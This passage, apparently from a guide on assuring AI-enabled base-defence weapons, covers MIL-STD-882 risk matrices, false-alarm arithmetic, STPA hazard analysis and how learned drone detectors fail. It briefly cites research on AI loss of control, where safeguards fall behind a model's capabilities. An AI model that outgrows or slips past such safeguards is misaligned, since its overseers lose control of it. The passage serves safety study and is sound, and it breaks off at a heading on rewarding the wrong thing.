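"Hostile" is the hardest word to replace because it describes an intention, which a camera can't detect. A testable definition relies on what sensors can measure or a clerk can look up. It therefore also covers a hobbyist's drone that has drifted over the boundary, and the people writing the definition have to decide whether they are willing to shoot that drone down. Lawyers will return to this definition in the legal review.

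A mechanical stop can enforce the prohibition on ever pointing the launcher at the village. But the prohibition on engaging aircraft with people aboard works only if the system recognises such aircraft, and sometimes it won't, so "never" in practice means some very low rate of these engagements. The statement of intended use should give that rate or name a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model.

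The line about other traffic, the weak point of the American guidance in the Gulf in 1988, also limits how widely a statement of intended use can be reused. Senior officials hope to field a single counter-drone analytics product across the U.S. military, according to Vincent (2026), in *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge*. Each base would need its own traffic figures, even if the software were identical.

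### The risk matrix in MIL-STD-882

American programmes classify hazards with MIL-STD-882, the Pentagon's standard for system safety. The current edition is revision E from 2012, as amended by the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023). A working group has identified 62 gaps in revision E. According to DeLuca and Vega's *MIL-STD-882E* (2024), a revision F will follow only if the group recommends one and the Pentagon's standardisation council approves.

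Under the Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), the original text of revision E, assessors give each hazard a severity category and a probability level. A catastrophic accident could kill someone, disable them totally and permanently, or cost $10 million or more. A critical one could cause a permanent partial disability, put at least three people in hospital or cost at least $1 million. Marginal accidents cost someone a day's work or more, or at least $100,000, and anything smaller is negligible. Each combination of severity and probability has a risk level:

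| Probability level | Example range | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | 1 in 10 or more | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | 1 in a million to 1 in 1,000 | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Below 1 in a million | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

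Another level is reserved for hazards that designers have eliminated, and no amount of training or warning can move a hazard into it. The numerical ranges come from an optional appendix. Assessors without suitable data use verbal descriptions instead, such as "likely to occur sometime in the life of an item".

The categories are coarse. Any accident that could kill someone counts as catastrophic, so a two-seat aircraft and an airliner with 290 people aboard fall in the same column. The "remote" row covers a thousandfold range of probability, so a team could make a system hundreds of times safer without changing its risk level.

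The Department of Defense's *DoDI 5000.88* (2020) requires an official to accept the risk before people are exposed to a known hazard. The programme manager can accept medium and low risks. Serious risks go to a program executive officer, who ranks above the programme manager, and high risks go to the chief acquisition official of the military service concerned. A representative of the users must also agree to any serious or high risk. Some of these titles may change, because the department, now called the Department of War, introduces "portfolio acquisition executives" in its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy*.

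#### Software control categories

Software needs different treatment. The Department of Defense considers the probability that a single software function will fail "difficult at best" to determine, and rules out basing it on historical data. Assessors therefore rate how much control the software has:

1. Autonomous: it controls hazardous equipment, and nothing can reliably detect an error and intervene in time.
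2. Semi-autonomous: independent safety mechanisms have time to intervene, or an operator must act at once on what the software displays.
3. Redundant fault-tolerant: a person or another system must complete the command, or use the information, and there are several independent safeguards.
4. Influential: it informs an operator's decisions, but avoiding an accident doesn't depend on the operator acting.
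5. No safety impact.

The control category and the severity together determine how much checking the software needs. If an accident could be catastrophic, software in either of the top two categories needs in-depth safety testing and analysis of its requirements, architecture, design and code. If the team skips any of this work, it must record the software's contribution to risk as high.

A base-defence system that fires by itself belongs in the autonomous category. Requiring an operator's approval could move it down to the redundant fault-tolerant category if that approval is an independent safeguard, as the category requires. An operator who sees only the model's own label and has a few seconds to respond is hardly independent of the model. A separate camera feed and enough time to look at it would better justify the lower category. The required code analysis would also give assessors little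 information about the learned model.

### Setting a target for false alarms

In an average month, the base's system flags 9.8 hostile drones and 9.9 harmless objects, so the share of alarms that are correct is:

9.8 ÷ (9.8 + 9.9) = 49.7%

A supplier could truthfully advertise this system as 99% accurate, since it labels about 990 of the 1,000 tracks correctly. But the operator needs to know how often an alarm is right, and that depends heavily on how many hostile drones there are. In a month with only one hostile drone, about 9% of the same model's alarms would be correct.

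The base can set a target error rate by working backwards from the number of false alarms it is prepared to tolerate. It tracks 11,880 harmless objects a year, so a 1% error rate produces about 119 false alarms. If the commander decides that the base can tolerate at most about one a year, the target is one false alarm per 11,880 harmless tracks, or roughly one in 10,000.

11,880 ÷ 10,000 = 1.19

A system that meets this target will produce about 1.2 false alarms a year before any human check. If they occur at random, the chance of at least one in a given year is about 70%. The target rate is one hundredth of the original, and if the system still catches 98% of hostile drones, about 99% of its alarms will be correct.

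Keeping that 98% may be difficult. The simplest way to reduce false alarms is to raise the score at which the model flags an object, but this usually lets more hostile drones through, and the base already misses about 2.4 a year. The statement has to set both rates, or the developers can meet one by giving up the other. It also has to specify where the rates apply, because on the stretch of coast with five times as many harmless objects, the same one-in-10,000 rate would allow about six false alarms a year. Proving that a system meets such a low rate is much harder than setting it.

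#### One risk at three levels

Most of the harmless objects are birds or drones, and hitting one would rarely kill anyone, so the main concern is the five light aircraft a month. Suppose that the system meets its target, that it mistakes light aircraft as often as anything else, and that every false alarm leads to a shootdown. The last assumption is deliberately pessimistic, and the true error rate for light aircraft may be higher or lower than assumed.

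A shootdown would be catastrophic, but its probability level depends on the unit of exposure. The Department of Defense's examples of suitable units include missile firings, flight hours and years of service. The base could choose any of these:

| Unit of exposure | Chance of a shootdown | Probability level | Risk level | Who may accept it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One harmless track | 1 in 2 million | Improbable | Medium | Programme manager |
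| One light aircraft passing | 1 in 10,000 | Remote | Serious | Program executive officer |
| One year at the base | 1 in 170 | Occasional | High | Service's chief acquisition official |

Every row describes the same danger to pilots, and the arithmetic is correct in each. If the team counted by track, a programme manager could accept the risk alone, but with the annual figure it would have to be accepted at the top of the service. The standard requires programmes to document their numerical definitions of probability, but they can still choose a convenient one. The team should choose the unit before it has any estimates. A year at the base is the best unit here because the same people fly past repeatedly.

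### When the people at risk have no say

The Department of Defense defines acceptable risk as the risk that the appropriate authority is willing to accept without further mitigation. This definition establishes who decides but not how that person should choose a level. The user representative does not speak for the public either. When a system enters service, the representative comes from a command or agency acting for the users. During tests, the representative comes from the command or agency responsible for the people exposed. A flying club outside the site, for example, would have no representative.

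The 2023 changes to the standard added mitigating civilian harm to its stated aims. Hales (2023), in *Department of Defense Joint System Safety Standards Working Group Status*, traces the changes to a Pentagon plan that called for safety reviews to consider features such as the ability to abort a weapon after launch. The new definition of civilian harm also covers, where practicable, harm to services that civilians depend on. DeLuca and Vega (2024), in *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response (CHMR)*, list clean water, food and electricity among these, so the base should check whether wreckage could fall on a pumping station or a power line. Hales's summary mentions no new role for civilians in accepting risk and no change to the matrix.

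One way to make up for this is to calculate the risk to the most exposed person instead of the average. Under the pessimistic assumption above, a flying instructor who makes all sixty passes a year has a 1-in-170 chance of being shot down each year, or about 11% over twenty years. Few people would accept such a risk from a neighbour's equipment, so the one-in-10,000 target is too lax for aircraft with people aboard. The base needs a much stricter limit for these aircraft, or a separate safeguard, such as holding fire whenever air traffic control reports a light aircraft nearby.

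The commander could object that under a stricter limit, more drones may get through and kill soldiers. People in the village may also be less safe, since the fuel depot could explode. These harms matter, but if all harms and benefits were added into one total, a large enough benefit to the base could justify almost any risk to the instructor. It would be better to set a ceiling on the risk to any one outsider first, then weigh harms and benefits below it. The civil aviation authority could help choose the ceiling, perhaps by considering what risk it would permit from a quarry or a rocket range beside the same flight path. Civilians in enemy territory have no such body to represent them, which is a reason to set their ceiling before a war starts, when commanders are under less pressure. People still disagree about who has the right to set it.

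### When not to build

Sometimes the statement of intended use shows that nobody should build the system. In a worked example on facial recognition for targeting, Conn and colleagues ask why such a system should exist at all, whether armed forces need to target individuals instead of facilities, and whether the system would reduce harm to bystanders. They also point out that a drone able to recognise a terrorist could help a dictator terrorise citizens.

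Shanahan proposes five levels of risk for military AI. The highest covers systems so dangerous that most states would agree not to use or even develop them, temporarily or permanently. The main example is AI that replaces human judgment in launching nuclear weapons. Autonomous weapons that keep learning in the field, with no possibility of human intervention, might also belong there. Purely defensive autonomous systems would normally count as medium risk. That is a doubtful starting point, because Patriot was defending troops when it shot down two friendly aircraft, and the crew of the Vincennes believed they were defending their ship. Shanahan does allow for context and for whether the effects are reversible, and an assessor can judge the danger to passing aircraft better from those factors than from whether a system is defensive.

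The base would have a strong case for stopping if villagers flew the same models of drone as the attackers and it could not tell them apart with any sensor or flight register. No threshold would then meet both targets. The base could still build the part of the system that warns the operator and leave out the part that fires interceptors. Nets over the fuel tanks might also protect them well enough to make an armed system unnecessary. It is easiest to consider these options seriously before the base has signed a contract.

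### How this step goes wrong

A system's use can gradually spread beyond its stated purpose, as the Army's use of Patriot's automatic mode did. At the base, a commander might turn the drone defences towards a nearby road to protect convoys. People might not think of this as a new use because the software would be the same, but the traffic and the ground under the interceptors would be different. The Department of Defense requires programme offices to track changes in a system's users and missions, and to have an official accept the risk again if it has risen.

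Reviewers can detect use beyond the intended-use statement by comparing the statement with the system's logs. Engagements in places or at times the statement doesn't cover are an obvious sign, and so is training material for tasks it doesn't cover. A statement older than the latest deployment order is also worth checking. The new use may be justified in an emergency, but somebody still has to record it and work out the new risk.

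Teams can also guess probabilities to get the risk level they want. One sign is several estimates just below a boundary, especially the one-in-a-million line, which separates catastrophic risks that a programme manager may accept from those that need a more senior signature. Another is an estimate that falls a whole level after a training course, with no new data, or stays the same when the system moves from the desert to the coast. Reviewers should ask what the team counted, over how many tracks, and in what unit. A team without data should use the verbal descriptions and say that they are a judgment. The dates in the hazard log can also help, because a risk level entered before the probability estimate probably determined it.

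## Finding hazards in the design

A hazard log lists only the hazards somebody has thought of, and a risk matrix only ranks them. To find the others before there is anything to test, engineers go through the drawings, interface documents and operating procedures with a systematic method. With the older methods, they mostly look for parts that could break. They would probably find the loose camera mount at the invented base this way, but not the merged paths, where every component worked to its specification.

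### Failure modes and fault trees

In failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), an engineer lists the ways each component could fail and works out what each failure would do to the rest of the system. To build a fault tree, the engineer writes an accident at the top of a page, such as "interceptor hits a light aircraft", and works backwards through the events that could lead to it, joining events with AND if they must all happen and with OR if any one of them is enough.

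If the engineer knows how often each event occurs, the tree also gives a probability. On the earlier pessimistic assumptions, the base had a 1-in-170 chance of shooting down a light aircraft in any year. Suppose it now holds fire whenever air traffic control reports a light aircraft nearby, and the link to air traffic control is down 1% of the time. A shootdown then requires the model to mislabel a light aircraft while the link is down, and multiplying 1 in 170 by 1% gives a yearly chance of about 1 in 17,000. This calculation is valid only if the two events are independent. If storms both bring down the link and blur the camera image, half of the model's errors about light aircraft might happen while the link is down, and the true figure would be about 1 in 340.

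An experienced engineer would add the storm to the tree as a shared cause, but nothing in the method prompts anyone to do so. Pereira, Lee and Howard (2006) complain in *A System-Theoretic Hazard Analysis Methodology for a Non-advocate Safety Assessment* that fault trees do not help analysts choose which events to include or know when they have finished. Calculated failure rates can also be badly wrong. Leveson and Thomas (2018) report in *STPA Handbook* that one manufacturer calculated that the cells in its aircraft batteries would vent once in 10 million flight hours, but two batteries malfunctioned within two weeks in 2013.

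Accidents in which nothing fails are a bigger problem for both methods. *An Engineering Perspective on Avoiding Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Leveson, 2019) describes a Navy pilot who carried out a planned test by aiming at the aircraft in front and firing a dummy missile. Apparently nobody knew that the software would switch to another missile if the selected one was badly placed. An antenna stood between the dummy and the target, so the software fired a live missile instead. NASA lost the Mars Polar Lander to a similar oversight. Engineers expected the lander's legs to produce false signals as they unfolded, but the software requirements did not mention this. The software registered a landing and shut off the engines 40 metres above the surface.

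An FMEA of the lander would have covered the failure of a leg or the computer, but neither failed. A fault tree could have included the false signals only if its author had already foreseen how the legs and software would interact.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find problems of this kind. Analysts using STPA treat safety as a matter of control. A controller is a person, program or organisation that gives commands and receives information about their results. It chooses commands using a process model, which is its picture of the current situation, held as beliefs in a person or stored data in a program. Many accidents happen because this picture is wrong. The captain of the Vincennes wrongly believed the aircraft was descending, and his decision to fire made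 sense given that belief.

The handbook's method has four steps, and the base can carry out all of them while its system is still only a design. Suppose the designers intend an operator to approve each engagement.

#### Losses and hazards

Analysts first list the losses that anyone with a stake in the system wants to avoid. At the base, these are harm to people nobody meant to attack, damage to civilian property or services, and damage to the base by a drone. They then list the states of the system that could lead to those losses:

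- H1: An interceptor is in flight towards an aircraft with people aboard.
- H2: An interceptor or its wreckage is falling towards the village.
- H3: A hostile drone is within 2 km of the fence and nothing is engaging it.

"The camera fails" does not belong on this list because it is a cause of a hazard, and a team that started from it might overlook the hazard's other causes. Leveson and Thomas recommend listing at most seven to ten hazards. They also advise against using the word "unsafe" in them, because the list is meant to define "unsafe".

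The designers write a constraint to rule out each hazard, such as "no interceptor may fly towards an aircraft with people aboard". They add a second constraint in case the first is violated, requiring the system to detect that an interceptor is heading for such an aircraft and to divert or destroy the interceptor in time. They therefore know, before choosing an interceptor, that they need one they can abort in flight.

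#### The control structure

The second step is a diagram of who controls what, and what information each controller gets back. It shows functions, not wiring. The same content fits in a table:

| Controller | Commands | Information it depends on | Source of that information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base commander | Rules for firing, hours of operation, hold fire | Local traffic, recent false alarms | Operator's reports, civil aviation authority |
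| Operator | Engage, cancel | What the object is, who else is nearby | Screen, camera, telephone to the control tower |
| Fire-control software | Launch, steer, self-destruct | Position, label and flight clearance of each object | Radar, learned model, airspace feed |

Even this level of detail can reveal gaps. The commander decides how freely the operator may fire, but hears about false alarms only if the operator chooses to report them. A log sent directly to the commander would close that gap with little effort.

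#### Unsafe ways to give a command

In the third step, analysts take each command in turn and look for four ways in which it could lead to a hazard:

1. The controller does not give it when the situation requires it.
2. The controller gives it when it is dangerous.
3. The controller gives it too early, too late or in the wrong order.
4. The command stops too soon or lasts too long.

The last of these applies only to commands that have a duration. At the base, "Engage" has a duration because the interceptor steers by the track until it hits, and the operator can cancel at any time until then.

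Each entry has to include the context that makes the command dangerous. "Operator gives 'engage'" describes normal operation, so the entry has to read "operator gives 'engage' when the object is a light aircraft". Leveson and Thomas also tell analysts to keep an entry even if a safeguard exists. A team at the base might cross out the light aircraft entry because the airspace feed lists every cleared flight, and would then never consider what happens when the feed is out of date.

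#### Causes and requirements

The fourth step is to work backwards from each unsafe action to its possible causes. The controller may have broken down, its procedure or program may be flawed, another controller may have given it a bad instruction, or its picture of the situation may be wrong. Analysts also look for cases in which the controller gives the right command and something else prevents the system from carrying it out. Each cause should lead to a requirement that somebody can build and test. For "engage", the results might include these:

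| Unsafe action | One possible cause | Design requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Not given while a hostile drone is inside the 2 km zone (H3) | Three drones arrive at once, and the one with the lowest score is off the bottom of the screen | Show every object in the zone without clearance, nearest first, whatever its score |
| Given when the object is a light aircraft (H1) | The airspace feed is stale, so the screen shows "no clearance" for an aircraft that has it | Show the age of the feed; after 10 seconds, show "clearance unknown" and require a call to the tower or a check of a separate camera |
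| Given when wreckage would drift into the village (H2) | The software predicts where wreckage will fall as if there were no wind | Use measured wind, and refuse to launch if the predicted area includes houses |
| Takes effect after the operator has cancelled it (H1) | The two commands travel by different channels, and "engage" is delayed | Number all commands, and discard any that is older than the last one received |
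| Lasts too long, after the paths of the drone and a light aircraft have merged (H1) | The interceptor follows a track number, which passes to the aircraft | Divert the interceptor if another aircraft comes within 200 m of the target's track |
| Stops before the drone is down (H3) | Smoke hides the drone, and the software records a hit | Record a hit only when radar confirms that the object has stopped flying |

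The stale feed shows how an ordinary fault becomes dangerous. Air traffic control sends a list of cleared flights every few seconds. When the link drops, the software keeps using the last list, as specified. A minute later, a light aircraft that is not on that list takes off nearby. The screen shows "no clearance", and the learned model happens to mislabel the aircraft as a drone. The two results seem to confirm each other, and the operator cannot tell that the clearance status comes from a list that is a minute old.

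An FMEA would probably include the broken link, perhaps with "list not updated" as its effect. The engineer would still have to notice that an old list looks the same as a new one on the screen. The 10-second limit is based on the speed of the traffic. A light aircraft at 180 km/h covers 500 metres in 10 seconds and could cross the whole 2 km zone in 40 seconds.

Some of these requirements conflict. Asking the operator to telephone the tower reduces the danger to aircraft but slows the response to a real attack, and an opponent who learned of the 200-metre rule could exploit it by flying drones close to an airliner. The designers must decide which risk to accept, because STPA does not settle this. They make the decision while changing it only means editing a document, and they can judge it against the limits in the statement of intended use.

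The mistake behind the second Patriot shootdown would also fit this format. The entry would be "battalion gives 'ready' while the launchers are in automatic mode and the software shows a false missile".

### The 2006 missile defence assessment

One of the first uses of STPA on a real system was an assessment of the U.S. Ballistic Missile Defense System for the Missile Defense Agency, shortly before deployment. Separate programmes had developed its radars, ships, command software and interceptors. Each programme had its own safety work, but the agency also needed to assess the risks of combining the components. One hazard was that the combined system might launch an interceptor by accident.

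The real design is not public, so Pereira and colleagues illustrate the work with a fictional interceptor system that resembles parts of it. A command called "fire enable" puts the launch station into a state in which it will accept orders to launch. The analysts took the command through the four types:

- Not given: no launch can follow. This could be a serious problem for the defence, but it does not contribute to an accidental launch.
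- Given wrongly: the launch station can now proceed towards a launch, if other mistakes follow.
- Mistimed: a command sent too early lengthens the period in which a mistake could lead to a launch. One that arrives out of order with "fire disable" could leave the station ready to fire when nobody intends it.
- Stopped too soon: this does not apply, because the command is a single message.

The analysts then looked for ways the system could wrongly send "fire enable". The fire-control computer sends it when an operator enters "weapons free" and there is at least one active track. The specification did not make clear what "active" meant, so the analysts asked the developers and learned that operators chose the criteria. A track could expire after a period without radar contact, after the predicted time of impact or after a confirmed interception. If an operator switched off all three options,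 no track would ever expire, and an accidental "weapons free" would trigger "fire enable" immediately, even with nothing in the sky.

The other published cause involves the simulators that crews regularly used in place of live interceptors to test the system. The launch station reported which of the two it was connected to. When someone switched from simulators to live interceptors, that report took a short time to arrive, and until it did, a command meant for the test could reach a live missile. No component had failed in either case. Leveson adds a third cause, in which "fire enable" and "fire disable" travel on different channels and arrive in reverse order.

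The assessment is good evidence that STPA can find problems that more conventional safety programmes have left in a large weapon system, but it does not show how many problems the method misses. The published accounts give no count of the scenarios the analysts found, and nobody has reported doing a fault tree of the combined system for comparison. Pereira was the missile defence system's safety officer and the two co-authors worked for an engineering firm, so all three had reasons to think well of the work.

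### How STPA compares with older methods

Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison, STPA found all the causes that fault trees, FMEA and similar methods had found, and many more, often involving software. They also say it took much less time and money. These are large claims from the people who developed and teach the method, and the handbook gives no figures to support them.

The most convincing comparisons are blind ones, in which analysts don't know that the design they are studying has already had an accident. The handbook says that in some of these, only STPA found the cause. *Generating Executable Software Requirements Through Hazard Analysis* lists one such test, which compared several methods on a high-pressure coolant injection system for the Electric Power Research Institute, a power-industry research body. Analyses of accidents whose causes are already known are less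 informative. For example, *A system theoretic safety analysis of friendly fire prevention* (2013) applies the accident model behind STPA to Patriot's shootdown of the British Tornado, but official inquiries had already traced the chain of errors.

The older methods are still useful, even where comparisons favour STPA. Cameras still work loose, and an FMEA is a quick way to work out what happens when they do. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026), about software that helps operators respond to hydrogen leaks, treats STPA as a complement to traditional techniques. That is probably the right approach for the base too.

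Failure-based methods can also cover a learned model if the analyst counts bad training data as a failure. Cruz, Hoopes and colleagues (2021) did this for AI aids in air and missile defence in *Evaluation of the Safety Risks in Developing and Implementing Automated Battle Management*. One of their trees traces an attack on non-hostile targets back to the training data.

### Applying STPA to AI systems

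One way STPA suits AI-enabled systems is that analysts do not have to assume that a part is faulty. According to *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), each AI might be operating exactly as its developers trained it and still lead to a hazard.

Recent work applies STPA to several kinds of AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) argues that developers of the most advanced models can use it early to shape the design, or later to find what needs fixing in systems already in service. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) covers the deployment of advanced general-purpose models. Its constraints include requirements that safeguards always match the model's actual capabilities, and that the system detect when those capabilities exceed the safeguards and either strengthen the safeguards or restrict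 the model. A military example of such a mismatch would be a software update that lets a drone defence system engage faster than its operator can check. *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (2026) proposes using STPA to find hazards in AI agents that use other software, then enforcing the resulting constraints with technical controls on where data can flow, so that safety doesn't depend on the agent behaving well.

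In the base's system, the learned model supplies a label and an operator gives the command. Analysts can assume the label is sometimes wrong and design the rest of the system to handle those errors, without knowing why the model makes them. All six requirements for "engage" take this approach without changing the model.

The analysis is harder when the learned model gives the commands itself. *RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) studies a simulated drone that delivers packages in a forest. Its controller learned to fly by reinforcement learning, using trial and error to maximise a numerical reward. Analysts can study a conventional autopilot's modules for navigation, obstacle avoidance and landing one by one. The learned controller has no such modules, because it goes straight from sensor readings to actions.

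Senczyszyn and colleagues, who include researchers from the U.S. Army, instead divided the mission into takeoff and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and landing, and looked for unsafe actions in each phase. To find the causes, they propose varying the conditions step by step and recording when the controller fails. These conditions include winds of up to 40 miles an hour, sensor readings up to five frames late, and the loss of up to half the field of view. The results define the conditions in which the drone can fly safely and show its developers what to add to the training.

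This is a sensible adaptation, but it replaces much of the reasoning in the fourth step with experiments. Developers need a trained controller before they can begin, which loses some of the advantage of working on paper. The experiments also cover only the disturbances someone chose to vary, and Senczyszyn and colleagues acknowledge that the method offers no formal guarantee for a learned controller.

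### A checklist of 565 questions

Another way to anticipate failures is to collect concerns that other people have already raised. Stumborg, Roh and Rosen (2021), in *Dimensions of Autonomous Decision-making*, did this for the U.S. Navy at CNA, a federally funded research centre. They and their colleagues read almost 200 documents, including military doctrine, national AI strategies, studies of self-driving cars and facial recognition, and papers from groups that want to ban autonomous weapons. They extracted 4,641 "risk elements", then removed duplicates and items outside the study's scope, which left 565, each phrased as a question.

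The questions fall into 13 groups. One covers whether a human is legally accountable for the system at all times, and another covers preventing loss of command and control. Others cover recognising protected people and objects, recording what the system did, and whether a mission lasts so long or covers so much ground that the original risk assessment no longer applies.

The list has two intended uses. Buyers can turn a question into a contractual requirement. At the base, "Can the operator stop an interceptor after launch?" would become "The operator shall be able to stop an interceptor up to two seconds before impact", which a tester can check. Commanders can go through the questions before an operation, as pilots go through a checklist before takeoff. Stumborg and colleagues also recommend making features that support ethical use a key performance parameter, the Pentagon's term for an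 attribute so important that the contract must set a measurable standard for it.

They didn't rank the 565 questions, because the importance of each depends on the operation. They also didn't think the number of documents mentioning a risk was a good guide to its importance. Only two documents mentioned recognising an act of surrender, for example, although few things could matter more in many battles. The decision not to rank the questions is reasonable, but it leaves a busy commander to choose among them, and one who doesn't understand the system may choose badly.

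The checklist and STPA find different hazards. A checklist is quick, and it can raise an issue a team would never have considered, such as surrender. But its questions are general, and nobody could write a question about the 200-metre rule without knowing this design. The study also left out concerns that autonomy does not introduce, even important ones. A stale airspace feed can mislead the crew of a weapon with no AI, so a team that relied on the checklist alone might well miss that hazard.

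### What these methods cannot do

The four types of unsafe action may be complete, as the handbook says, but they don't list the contexts that make an action unsafe. "Given wrongly" covers every situation in which firing would be a mistake, but an analyst still has to think of the light aircraft, the wreckage and the wind. Beginners find the last step, building scenarios, particularly hard. *STPA Step 4 Building Scenarios* (Thomas, 2025) offers a more formal procedure for practitioners who get stuck and a way to review scenarios for gaps.

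Experiments with language models give some idea of how much an analysis depends on the analyst. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that has language models carry out STPA. The tool creates a blank entry for every combination of controller, command and type of unsafe action, so that none is left out. With models from five companies, the analyses contained between 45 and 183 unsafe actions per system, though some of that spread presumably reflects differences between the systems. In a more controlled test, the models analysed the tool itself, and the researchers counted how many of 21 safety principles for such tools emerged from the analysis. A stronger pair of models recovered 18 and a weaker pair 12, although both worked to the same form and either could produce a long, tidy document.

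STPA also produces no probabilities, because analysts assume a worst-case environment and look for anything that could go wrong, however often it happens. This is useful early on, when any number would be a guess, but the official who has to accept the risk needs a probability level for the risk matrix. *A System Theoretic Approach to Risk Analysis* (2021) suggests ranking the scenarios by how effective their mitigations are. A scenario mitigated only by a warning to the operator would then rank as riskier than one in which a device physically prevents the launch. The ranking helps a team decide what to fix first, but establishing whether the flying instructor's risk is below the ceiling takes data on how often the model errs and how often the feed goes stale.

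Analysts can also miss hazards when they use the control diagram, because it shows commands and information but usually not physical distance. They could complete it without noticing that the launcher stands beside the fuel depot, which they would see by walking around the site.

The most serious limit for AI-enabled systems is that a learned model has no specification to check against. The missile defence analysts found the problem with expired tracks by reading the requirements, noticing that one word was vague and asking the developers what it meant. Analysts can't do this with a model that labels drones, because even its developers would have to run it to find out how it labels a pelican. They can use STPA to identify where a false label would be dangerous, but not to predict which objects the model will mislabel.

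Leveson draws a stronger conclusion from this, at least for nuclear command and control. She would prohibit AI there because she thinks nobody can assure it, now or in the foreseeable future, even with the newer methods of analysis. Her argument is persuasive for nuclear weapons, since one error could be catastrophic and simpler hardware has worked for decades. It is less persuasive for the base, where designers can surround the model with checks that do not depend on it, and where the alternative may be an exhausted soldier with binoculars. It is still a reason not to treat a completed STPA as proof that the model itself is safe.

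### Telling a real analysis from paperwork

Reviewers can start by checking when the hazard analysis was finished. If the design was already final, the analysis probably had little influence on it. Reviewers can also pick five requirements from the analysis and ask to see the drawing, code or procedure that changed because of each one. If nothing changed, either the design already met the requirements or nobody used the results.

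The wording of the entries can also show how well the team did the analysis. "Operator engages unsafely" gives no context and could apply to any weapon programme. "Operator engages when he wrongly believes the object is a drone" is more specific, but it gives a cause where it should describe the actual situation, so the team may not look for other causes. A cell marked "not applicable" should include a reason, as the missile defence analysts gave for "stopped too soon". If nearly all the causes are broken parts or operator error, the team has probably done an FMEA in a different format. If its answer to most of them is "provide more training", it has avoided criticising the design.

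A good analysis also contains facts that can be learned only by asking someone. Pereira and colleagues cited system documents to support their findings, and learned how tracks expired by interviewing developers. At the base, the equivalent would be a note recording that the airspace feed had dropped out eleven times in the past year, and the name of the controller who supplied the figure.

If a system can kill people, a second team is worth paying to analyse its most dangerous commands without seeing the first team's work. Suppose the first team finds 40 ways in which "engage" could go wrong, the second finds 30, and 24 are on both lists. Together they have found 46. Ecologists use overlaps like this to estimate how many fish are in a lake, and the same calculation gives 40 × 30 ÷ 24, or 50 in total, so about four remain undiscovered. The real number is probably higher, because both teams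 will tend to find the obvious ones. If only six were on both lists, the estimate would be 200, and the base should not sign off the design.

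## Building and checking the learned model

A hazard analysis can't predict which objects a model will mislabel, so developers have to learn that from the training data and from experiments on the model, and they won't learn all of it. Holland Michel (2021), in *Known Unknowns*, a study for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, warned that autonomous military systems will have failures that are certain to occur but impossible to anticipate. Developers can still look for the five ways in which many of these errors arise.

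### Why learned models surprise their makers

#### Distribution shift

A model learns patterns that held in its training data, and some stop holding when the place, the season or the sensor changes. Vilhurin, Sydorskyi and Shevtsov (2026), in *Acoustic UAV Detection in Battlefield Scenarios*, tested a detector from the Ukrainian developer Zvook that listens for small drones. It caught 94% of the drones in winter recordings but only 60% in spring recordings from combat zones that were new to it. The drones sounded much the same in both seasons, but the background noise had changed. An improved detector caught 74% of the spring drones and raised fewer false alarms. At the invented base, a fall to 60% would mean missing four hostile drones a month instead of one every five months.

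Changing the camera can have a similar effect. Lenhard, Kels and Koch (2026), in *What Limits Thermal Infrared Drone Detection?*, used recordings of the same drone flights from two thermal cameras. When tested on the second camera's images, a model trained on the first camera's images scored about a third lower than a model trained on the second's. There was almost no loss in the other direction. A successful switch from one sensor to another is therefore poor evidence that the reverse switch will work.

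Opponents can cause a distribution shift just by flying differently. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), interceptors that had learned to chase other drones sometimes failed or crashed when their opponents hovered or flew erratically.

#### Accidental cues

A model uses whatever separates the categories in its training data, even if that has nothing to do with the objects it is meant to recognise. In *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, Shaya (2026) trained a model on MSTAR, a set of radar images of ten military vehicles that researchers have used as a benchmark for more than 25 years. The model named the right vehicle 99% of the time. Shaya then blanked out the middle of every image, leaving a thin frame of ground with no vehicle in it, and trained the model again. It still named the right vehicle 73% of the time,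 compared with 10% for guessing.

Researchers have known about this flaw in MSTAR since 2004, but Shaya also found it in a newer, larger dataset of 40 civilian vehicles. A model that saw only the background was right 63% of the time, compared with 2.5% for guessing. Accuracy on whole images fell from 97% in the training scenes to 23% in new ones. It rose to 31% when Shaya showed the model only the vehicle, so the misleading background explains only part of the fall.

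The base could create the same problem by filming hostile drones over a test range and birds over its own runway. The model might then learn to recognise the range rather than the drones. The camera's display can also become a cue. Lenhard and colleagues found that text superimposed on the image sometimes triggered a false detection.

#### Models that score alike and behave differently

Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, adapted a speech-recognition model six times, changing only the random seed, a number that determines such things as the order of the training examples. On new recordings of the kind used in training, the six models' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points. On a more varied collection of speech, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the model that had done best on the familiar kind of speech did worst.

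Drone detection is very different from speech, so the size of the effect may not be the same. But the developers at the base would also have to choose among models that look equally good, and if they went by the highest score alone, they might pick the one that performs worst in new conditions.

#### Confident errors

Most classifiers can assign only the categories they were trained on. If these are "drone", "bird" and "light aircraft", the model will label a paraglider as one of the three, possibly with a high confidence score.

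Shaya tested a related problem by training a model on 40 vehicles seen from one angle and on 30 of them from a second, much steeper angle as well. When the model saw the other ten from the steeper angle, it was right only 9% of the time, and in 90% of cases it named one of the 30. It was right 22% of the time when it had seen none of the vehicles from that angle, so the extra images of some vehicles had made it worse at recognising the rest. Shaya calls such mistakes confident, but the experiment counted labels and did not measure confidence scores. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) summarises older experiments in which confidence scores became less reliable under distribution shift, even where accuracy partly held up.

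#### Rewarding the wrong thing

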